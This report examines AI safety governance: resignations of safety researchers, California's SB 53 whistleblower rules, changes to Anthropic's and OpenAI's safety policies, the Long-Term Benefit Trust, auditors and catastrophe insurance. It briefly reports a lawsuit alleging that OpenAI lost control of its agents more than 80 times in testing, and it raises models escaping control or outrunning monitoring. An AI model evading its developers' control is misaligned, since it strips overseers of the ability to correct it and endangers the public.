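Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention, wasn't safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. Some people suspected a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's share listing. State of AI thought this unlikely, because the banks selling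 the shares wouldn't want news coverage of claims that the company's product could kill people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger the next day but didn't resign. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%, though he said the risk from current models was low. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called The Information's article about Astra "confused", but he also worried about an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor. People who leave and people who stay can therefore share much the same fears, and they may differ over whether they can do more good inside the company.

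### How much weight to give people who leave

Former staff know things outsiders can't, such as which warnings managers ignored. They may also be more believable after they leave. Brundage thought people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype.

Former safety staff who speak publicly are a self-selected group. In a hypothetical safety team of 50, ten people think the company is reckless and 40 think it is careful enough. Five of the critics resign, and four of them publish their reasons. Four of the 40 leave for better pay or to move house, and none of them writes about it. All the public statements then come from critics, although 80% of the team thought the company was careful enough.

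Silence from staff who stay is also weak evidence that they aren't worried. They have salaries, unvested shares and colleagues to think about, and some may privately be as worried as those who left. An anonymous survey of the whole team would be much better evidence than either group's public statements.

Testimony from staff who object is most useful when it is specific enough to check. Leike's complaint about compute, for example, matched what other sources told reporters. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts were right. Coxon's work gave him a close view of how models are built, but not necessarily of how Anthropic's safety teams handled what they found. He also made a prediction that people can check when he told The Wall Street Journal that, in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the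 end of 2027.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the most specific law for AI whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026, and its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. That probably includes most safety researchers but not someone in Coxon's job, and it excludes contractors.

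To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter, because the danger doesn't have to involve breaking another law. But a general fear that AI is moving too fast would probably not be specific enough.

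The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally pass reports to directors at least quarterly.

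SB 53 bars a developer from using any policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent a protected report. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But neither law gives an employee a general right to share secrets with outsiders.

A company could still respond to a protected report by firing the employee for some other breach of confidentiality. The employee would then have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. If they do, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired them anyway.

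If Korbak sued under SB 53, his conversations with METR would be a poor basis for the claim. His warnings to managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models would support it better, if he could tie them to a specific catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

Other laws cover some of the people SB 53 leaves out. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager. Since Anthropic's listing, federal securities law has also protected its staff who report that the company is misleading shareholders, which could include misleading them about safety. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and an employer can't use a contract to stop a protected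 report.

Reports from safety staff may soon be useful to California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI safety researcher who knew of a catastrophic danger described in any records OpenAI withheld could report it to his office without the company's permission.

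## Rules and company structures meant to protect safety work

A safety researcher's warning won't stop a release unless someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. Developers' safety policies and unusual ownership structures are meant to give someone that power, and outside evaluators, laws and insurers could give them some reason to use it. How well any of these works depends on who can change it, what happens if the company violates it, and whether it has ever cost the company money.

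### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause if the danger from its models grew faster than its safeguards improved. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

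Jared Kaplan, the co-founder in charge of the policy, said that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors advanced quickly. If the most careful developer stops, it loses the revenue and models it needs for safety research, and less careful developers determine the pace of development. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

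The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise. The new condition also gives the least protection in a close race. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team takes more care the further ahead it is, and version 3.0 makes much the same behaviour company policy.

Anthropic itself can change the policy. Under the previous version, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The trustees didn't publicly object to dropping the pledge.

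The original pledge apparently never stopped a training run, but the policy did add to Anthropic's costs. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. These protections included classifiers of the kind that had raised Claude's running costs by about 24% in an earlier test. Anthropic paused training in 2026 after it had dropped the pledge, so the pauses are evidence of its managers' judgement rather than of a binding rule.

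### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

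OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack from 1% to 3%. Safeguards that keep it at 1% are clearly worth having. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the chance rises to 3% even if OpenAI keeps its own. Dropping OpenAI's safeguards as well might add only 0.1 percentage points, because most attackers could already use the rival's model.

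This reasoning works much better for misuse than for alignment. If OpenAI's own model might escape its control, a rival's reckless release doesn't make that model safer. Other companies could also use the exception. Ten companies that each add 0.1 points would together add a full point, though each could say its own share was too small to matter.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception. Its executives decide how to apply the framework, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse their decisions. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development in August 2026.

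Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has broken its own policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its safety framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A company can easily excuse itself when it writes a rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied.

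### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic's stated public purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. The company warns investors that it may therefore delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

The duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price would be enough. A hospital that lost its files to AI-written malware could not sue under this duty unless it owned that many shares. Courts also accept almost any balance that informed directors with no personal interest in the decision could sensibly have chosen.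 The status therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Delaware law normally requires only the board's approval and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, which was a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

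### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares. The table draws on the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Holder | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Generally has no vote on other shareholder matters |
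| Founders' company (Class F) | Casts 50.1% of the general vote, including for the other directors | Loses the share once it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days |
| Public shareholders and others (Class A) | Cast the remaining 49.9% | Can't outvote the founders, but their votes decide how the founders' share votes if most founders can't agree |
| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | Get no financial rights from these shares |
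| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Share in profits like Class A holders | Have no votes except where the law requires them |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four people can decide most shareholder votes.

The trust can't directly stop a release. It also can't directly fire the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But the trustees could replace the directors they appoint with people willing to do either, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a boardroom crisis at Anthropic like OpenAI's.

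That route works only if the trust's directors are a majority of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted four trust seats on the seven-seat board in early October 2026, with one of the four empty. The vacancy left three trust directors and three others, so Dario Amodei, who could break ties as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote on any question that divided the two groups. Anthropic planned to change its charter again for the listing.

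The trustees choose their own successors and have a fifth seat to fill. Lichtenberg lists the four who held office in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of them made a career in AI alignment, unlike Paul Christiano, who was a trustee in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not one for AI safety. It may not need to understand every test if it appoints directors who do. The board's safety and risk committee, however, consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

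### Who can overrule the trust

The people who can overrule the trust have been harder to identify. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. They called the trust a "modest experiment".

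Critics thought this check might leave the trust with no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch". The loops post found no such power in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

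Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but much less protected from the people it supervises. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release models faster would have to persuade the founders, who would need only their employees' support to overrule the trust.

Staff might refuse, and some joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. But many also own shares and could lose money from a delay. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so a fall of $8.30 in the share price, a tenth of the offer price, would cost each of them about $2 billion. If they had already given away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged, each would lose about $400 million.

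The founders could give shares away without weakening their control, because the Class F vote doesn't depend on how many they own. Once most of the founders have left and the share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. An investor who won every contested seat at one annual election could then replace only about a third of the board, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

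Founder control protects safety only if the founders want safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* cites Meta as a warning. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue. These outside investors were pressing for more caution, but Meta's founder had enough votes to ignore them.

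Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Buyers didn't seem to mind, since the shares sold above the planned price range. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, suggest that unequal voting rights needn't hurt returns. Over three years, technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class of shares did slightly worse than comparable ones. This may be because stronger companies find it easier to insist on founder control. No public record shows the trust forcing Anthropic to give up a sale, so investors have had little reason to demand a lower share price for the risk.

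### OpenAI's foundation

A board can have full legal power and still lose, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The nonprofit board, which had no duty to increase profits, fired chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable shares, Altman was back within five days and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and its main supplier of money and computing power.

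When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they didn't accuse him of a particular safety failure, and their vague explanation made it harder to win support. A board that could point to a failed safety test might do better. But Altman was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board, which may discourage directors at OpenAI or Anthropic from trying something similar.

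In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee, led by Zico Kolter, can order OpenAI to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

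On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than anything Anthropic has published, because a named safety committee can stop a product directly. OpenAI also accepted the terms in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can take it to court. It would need to go back to them to change the terms. One commentator told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change them if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

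The foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have none in Anthropic. Its stake of about a quarter of OpenAI would be worth more than $300 billion at the valuation OpenAI sought in autumn 2026. The foundation needs that wealth for its charitable work, so a decision that lowers OpenAI's value also leaves it with less to spend on curing diseases.

Kolter's committee has never publicly blocked a release that management wanted. It may have done so privately, or executives may have held models back because they expected it to object. OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't disclosed whether the committee had any part in the decision.

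### Evaluators and auditors

Developers can also let outsiders check their work. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to accept embedded evaluators, so each decided what its evaluators could see and publish. If a company breaks its agreement, an evaluator can complain or leave, but it can't fine the company or stop a release. It can put pressure on the company mainly through publicity, which is more effective if it can publish without the company's approval.

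On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it morally binding.

The result of an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards and can be sued if they miss a fraud. AI has no equivalent standards, so an auditor may have to check whether a developer followed its own policy. A company that promised little could then pass more easily than one that promised a lot. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, as listed companies do, a strict auditor risks losing the client.

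Auditors could still verify some facts that companies now report unchecked. For example, an auditor with access to computing records could confirm how much compute a safety team received, or whether a required test took place before a release. Neither check requires agreement on how dangerous the model is.

So far, these arrangements have probably burdened developers little beyond taking up staff time and causing some embarrassment. The burden would be greater if an evaluator found a serious fault just before a launch and the company felt obliged to delay it.

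### What the laws require

None of the main laws sets a minimum budget or number of staff for safety work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest.

| Rule | What it asks of a frontier developer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Give the people responsible for managing severe risks suitable staff, money, information and compute, under the oversight of top management | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaking the underlying AI Act |
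| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

Illinois' SB 315 takes a broadly similar approach to the other two state laws, built around written safety plans.

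OpenAI managers reportedly refused repeated requests for chips from the company's Superalignment team. Under the EU code, a regulator could ask about a dispute like this, and the company would have to explain why it thought the team's resources were suitable. Under SB 53, the same refusals would be a violation only if they breached the company's published framework.

"Suitable" is vague, so a company can argue that 2% of its compute is enough. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it manages severe risks properly.

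At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take less than eight minutes to bring in enough revenue to pay a $1 million Californian fine, while a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A hundred Californian fines would total only $100 million, though even one could hurt the company through publicity and any lawsuits that followed.

Unlike a frontier safety policy alone, SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might later want to break. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though there is no evidence that the law was the cause.

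If a state required developers to spend 10% of their research budgets on safety, they could relabel product testing and security work to reach that figure. A rule about results, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, would be harder to evade, but enforcing it would require tests that nobody yet trusts. Governments may have chosen to require published documents partly because officials can check whether a company has published them.

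### How compulsory insurance could work

Insurance could put a price on risk, so a regulator would not have to decide how much each company should spend. In the earlier worked example, a manager refused to spend a second $100 million on safety because the developer would bear only $8 billion of an accident's $200 billion cost.

Now suppose the law makes the developer liable for the whole loss and requires it to insure against that loss. An insurer whose premium exactly equals the expected payout would charge $5 billion after the first $100 million of safety spending, when the chance of an accident is 2.5%, and about $3.3 billion after the second, when it is 1.7%. The second $100 million would save the developer nearly $1.7 billion in premiums, so the manager would approve it. The developer would keep spending until it reached $900 million, the best amount for everyone, and its premium would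 then be $1 billion.

This works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the insurer covers every loss and charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the developer saves nothing by spending more on safety. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. The insurer could reduce it by making the developer pay part of any loss. If the developer had to pay the first $8 billion itself, it would go back to spending $100 million on safety.

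Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the effect of moral hazard. Insurers can set premiums by risk, inspect their customers, refuse cover, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But some have underpriced risks to win business from competitors, and others have encouraged customers to meet safety requirements only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

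Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate that lets every developer buy shallow cover from any insurer. He would require deep cover for catastrophes only, from one specialised insurer serving the few major developers, because it would have time to understand them and wouldn't need to cut prices to keep them. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would also bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it covers, because that leaves the firm's money at risk much as before.

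If five developers insured each other through a mutual, each would lose money when any of the others had an accident. This would give them a reason to inspect each other and to share safety methods, which competition otherwise discourages. But if they split every loss equally, each would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own accident, so the mutual would have to charge riskier members more. Those members would probably dispute their risk ratings.

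Insurance could also correct managers' overconfidence, because an insurer that believed the chance of an accident was 5% would charge for 5% even if the managers believed it was 1%. But the insurer could also be wrong, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. It would have to rely on expert judgement, near-misses and tests. Trout points to cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism as other catastrophes that insurers have had to price.

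Frontier developers don't appear to face such a mandate, and they buy little insurance voluntarily. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source put it much lower. That would cover at most 0.15% of the loss in the example. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For comparison, American nuclear reactor operators must jointly contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor after a large accident, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. The accident in the example would cost more than twelve times that total.

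A government could require as much insurance as the market can supply and promise to pay for losses above that limit. Developers would then have a reason to prevent accidents up to the limit, but taxpayers would bear the cost of anything worse unless the government charged developers for its promise. If the insurance covered less than the developer's own wealth, it would add little to the threat of a lawsuit, apart from the insurer's inspections and independent estimate of the risk. At the end of September, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone were more than eight times the nuclear industry's pool.
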